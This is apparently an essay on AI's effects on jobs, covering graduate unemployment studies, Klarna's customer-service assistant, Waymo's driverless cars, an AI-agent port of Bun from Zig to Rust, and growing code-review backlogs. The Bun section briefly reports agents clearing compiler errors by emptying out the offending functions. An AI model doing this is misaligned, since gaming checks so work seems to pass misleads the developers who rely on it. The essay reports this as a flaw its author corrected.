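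Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree. They used the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Counting people who want a job but are not officially unemployed added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion.

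The results conflict less than they appear to. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates in all subjects, while the Census Bureau paper isolates the most exposed subjects. An accounting graduate who takes a job in a café has lost a good deal of income but is not unemployed. AI may also have hurt young people without degrees, since in ADP's data the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is wide in occupations with few graduates. If so, they are a poor comparison group.

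### Exposed occupations and adopting firms

Most of this research ranks occupations by exposure to AI and compares their trends. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes it as inconclusive. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no link between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

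| Study | How it measures AI | Does it separate automation from augmentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ratings of tasks, and conversations with Claude | Yes, by type of conversation |
| Hampole and colleagues | Each firm's AI systems, matched to tasks | No, but it separates average from concentrated exposure |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers' use and employers' policies | No, but it records new tasks, including checking |
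| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Job adverts that involve generative AI | No, but it separates productivity from changes in who does which tasks |
| Bonin and colleagues | Firms' first reported use | No |
| Kaymak | Exposure of occupations | No |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | Exposure of degree subjects | No |

Comparing firms and comparing occupations can give different answers even when both comparisons are accurate. Suppose two bookkeeping firms each have 40 clients and ten clerks, and each client needs ten hours of work a week. One firm adopts AI, cuts the time per client to seven hours, lowers its fee and wins 17 clients from the other. It now has 57 clients and still needs ten clerks, while its rival has 23 clients and needs six. Comparing the two firms suggests that AI protected jobs, even though the total number of clerks has fallen by a fifth, from 20 to 16.

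In Denmark, workplaces that adopted AI did no better or worse than others, so lost clients can explain the fall in early-career jobs there only if gains and losses happened to cancel out. Firms might also stop hiring juniors before they use AI because they expect it to do the work soon, and comparing adopters with others would not reveal this either.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare firms that had adopted AI with other firms, because ADP removes its clients' names. Instead, they grouped American states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This is weaker evidence than a record of which employers had bought Claude, because states with heavy use also have more technology and finance firms.

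## Company cases: moving to unsupervised machines, and moving back

Payroll records can show that a firm employs fewer juniors than before, but not what its managers decided or why. Company cases give the order of events and the managers' stated reasons. They are poor evidence of how common a decision is, because journalists and researchers choose firms that did something striking. Stated reasons can also mislead, since a chief executive who credits AI for a smaller workforce impresses investors more than one who blames weak sales.

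### Customer service: Klarna's partial return to people

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models that answered customers directly. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total, and Customer Experience Dive reports that it resolved them in under two minutes on average. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024).

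That figure implies that one agent would handle about 3,300 chats a month, or one every three minutes of working time. Agents could do that only if they handled several chats at once or most questions were trivial. If each agent took one chat at a time and spent ten minutes on it, the same work would need about 2,400 agents. The claim therefore depends on how fast Klarna assumed people work.

Klarna's own workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year because it did not replace people who left, and Finextra reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to get down to 2,000. The assistant mostly affected a different group, the few thousand outsourced customer service agents, whose job losses don't appear in Klarna's headcount. Klarna had also laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so it had other reasons to shrink.

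In May 2025 Siemiatkowski changed course. FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring* reports that he admitted the AI had cut costs but lowered quality, and that customers would now always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Klarna was testing "an Uber-type of setup", in which staff log in and work remotely, and hoped to replace its outsourced agents this way.

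| Date | The assistant | People |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two-thirds of chats, "700 agents" | Outsourced agents take the rest |
| December 2024 | In use | Klarna has stopped hiring |
| May 2025 | Still two-thirds of inquiries | Pilot of remote agents, with further staff cuts expected |
| Early 2026 | "More than 850 agents" | People serve premium customers |

The assistant kept its share of the work, although newspapers called this a reversal. Klarna changed who does the remaining third and how easily customers can reach them. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* notes that Klarna still expected its workforce to shrink. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a page on an investor-research site, gives the latest figure here, for early 2026, which suggests that the assistant's workload has grown since.

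Klarna's statistics did not show a problem. By May 2025 response times had improved by 82 per cent since the launch and repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the averages hid a minority of cases, such as disputed debts, where a bad answer does far more harm than a slow one. Customers may leave months after such an answer, which would explain why Klarna took a year to react. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares in New York, which it did in September 2025, so prospective investors were an audience for both the boast and the retreat.

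### Customer service: a lasting switch and a firm that kept its advisers

Lunar, a Danish digital bank, seems to have switched permanently. Its technology chief told Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, that 80 per cent of customer sessions end without involving a person. Of those sessions, 70 per cent get the top satisfaction score, a higher share than when people answered everything.

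The comparison favours the AI because people used to answer every question, while the AI's scores cover only the sessions it could finish, which are probably the easier ones. Sessions that customers abandon may also count as ending without a person. Still, Lunar's customers can reach a member of staff when the AI fails, an option Klarna had to restore.

L'Oréal kept its advisers and gave them AI. To issue a discount code, advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes, and now they type a request. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that handling time fell by 64 per cent.

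By the definitions used here, Klarna automated most of its chats and L'Oréal augmented its advisers. But if Klarna's chats had all been equally long, automating two-thirds of them would have cut agents' hours per case by 67 per cent, almost the same reduction as at L'Oréal. Either firm would then need roughly three times as many cases to use the same total hours of labour.

### Driving: when watching takes as long as doing

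With driver assistance, a car steers and brakes while a person watches the road, ready to take over. Google tried this around 2013 by lending employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. Cameras showed some of them using their phones, and one asleep. Google gave up on driver assistance and aimed for a car with no driver, a project that became the company Waymo.

Cost also favours removing the person. Supervising a car takes as long as driving it, so a taxi firm saves no wages until the car runs without a supervisor. In such a case, a firm skips the stage in which people check the machine's work. Waymo did employ safety drivers for years, but it did so to find out how good the car was.

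In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Remote staff advise the car in unclear situations, but its software does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and that it had given 15 million in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

The wage saving alone would have justified removing the driver much earlier, at a level of safety nobody would accept. Suppose a five-mile trip costs $10 in driver's pay, a death costs the firm $10 million, and the car costs no more to run without a driver. The firm then breaks even at one death per million trips, or one per five million miles. American roads have about one death per 80 million miles, so a firm that weighed only wages against damages would switch while its cars were still about 16 times as deadly as human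 drivers.

Regulators prevent this by setting their own threshold. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and operating commercially, rather than publishing a single accident rate that companies must meet. A second agency decides who may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 that agency let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Arizona required much less, and Waymo's service there began almost three years earlier, though Phoenix's wide streets and dry weather probably helped too.

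A company's cars would need to drive some 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they have a lower death rate than the average driver. The required distance is about 3/x miles, where x is the average driver's death rate per mile. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, so the company's safety case rests on less severe crashes, which are more common. Waymo reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its own researchers made that comparison, using crash records that regulators also receive.

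Cruise was forced back from driverless operation after a crash. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same month and accused the company of withholding footage. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. One error can end a driverless firm's business because, as at Cruise, every car runs the same software and one crash casts doubt on the whole fleet. When a taxi driver causes a crash, the other taxis keep running.

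### Software: a million lines that nobody read in full

Bun is a free program that runs, builds and tests JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner wrote it in the programming language Zig, but mistakes in how it managed memory kept causing crashes, so he wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner has a stake in how the project is seen, because he works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier, but the code is public.

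Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then had as many as 64 agents work on all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. Almost none of the code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms Bun supports.

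The suite makes more than a million checks, and Sumner says he did not skip or delete any tests. He watched the agents' output and read parts of the new code beside the old. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. For example, when agents got rid of compiler errors by emptying out the functions that caused them, he tightened the rules for the reviewing agents.

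The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the port, and says the team would never have spent that time on it. If so, the agents replaced no one's work, and the port is an example of cheaper production leading to more output.

Reading the new code would have removed most of the advantage. The change added about a million lines, and an engineer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them. Sumner could skip this review because a port is unusually easy to check. The new program should behave like the old one, and the team had already written tests that run on either version.

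In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that tests which missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be trusted to catch them in a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, but the objection is good, because tests only check behaviour that somebody thought to test. By July users and developers had found 19 faults that the port introduced. Several came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently, which a quick reader would also miss.

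However, the new version fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic moved Claude Code onto the Rust version in June. The general release came on 20 August, according to the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026). For this program the port looks like a good decision, though faults in rarely used code may take longer to appear.

Few projects have conditions as favourable as Bun's. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on computing. The team behind .NET, Microsoft's platform for building software, was more cautious because a mistake in its core code can affect many businesses. Microsoft reports that its coding agent proposed 878 changes to that code in ten months and the team accepted 535, or 61 per cent. Most of the proposed changes were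 presumably fixes and new features, so people had to judge each one because there was no older program to check them against.

### Software: the firm that ordered a doubling

In most software firms, a developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it goes into the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

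The company met the target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the researchers cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

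Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's shares to every 100 pull requests the company handled at the start.

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
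| Total | 100 | 310 |
| An AI reviewed it, with or without a person | 19 | 260 |

Reviews with written comments grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, which suggests people were already reviewing as carefully as their time allowed. Most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or had no human review. Late in the period, the company began to let AI approve some changes by itself.

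The number of unreviewed changes therefore rose ninefold even though people were doing more reviewing than before. The share of automated work and the demand for reviewers rose together because AI had produced so much more to check. The company left changes unreviewed because it ran out of reviewers, the situation that *Queue & AI* models, not because it had measured the AI's error rate and found it low enough.

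The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mild evidence that the missing reviews would not have caught much. But reversals only reflect faults that someone notices quickly, and poorly designed code can take years to cause trouble. The company also put no limit on what it paid for AI tools, so other firms may gain less.

### Who reviews when AI writes the code?

The same strain appears elsewhere, though most of the evidence comes from companies that sell tools to relieve it. In *What are code reviews even for?*, a newsletter from one such company, Houck (2026) reports that developers at Meta completed 51 per cent more changes a month and that each change had 106 per cent more lines. Together these increases would roughly triple the code per developer. The share of changes that colleagues review within a day is falling.

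In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45 per cent named review as the main bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey. Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, studied records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and also found that review holds firms back, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

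The bottleneck limits the productivity effect. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

Firms are responding by automating code review as well. In Kerner's survey, 47 per cent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and only 14 per cent had clear standards for reviewing AI's code and applied them consistently. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which already sells a coding agent, launched a set of agents that review pull requests in November 2026.

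AI review alone may not be enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up. Developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review, so this doesn't prove that it fails. Developers found it more useful when the company gave people time for reviewing, made developers check their code more before submitting it, and directed reviewers to the most important changes. Human reviewers were also moving from looking for faults in individual lines to judging a change's design and purpose.
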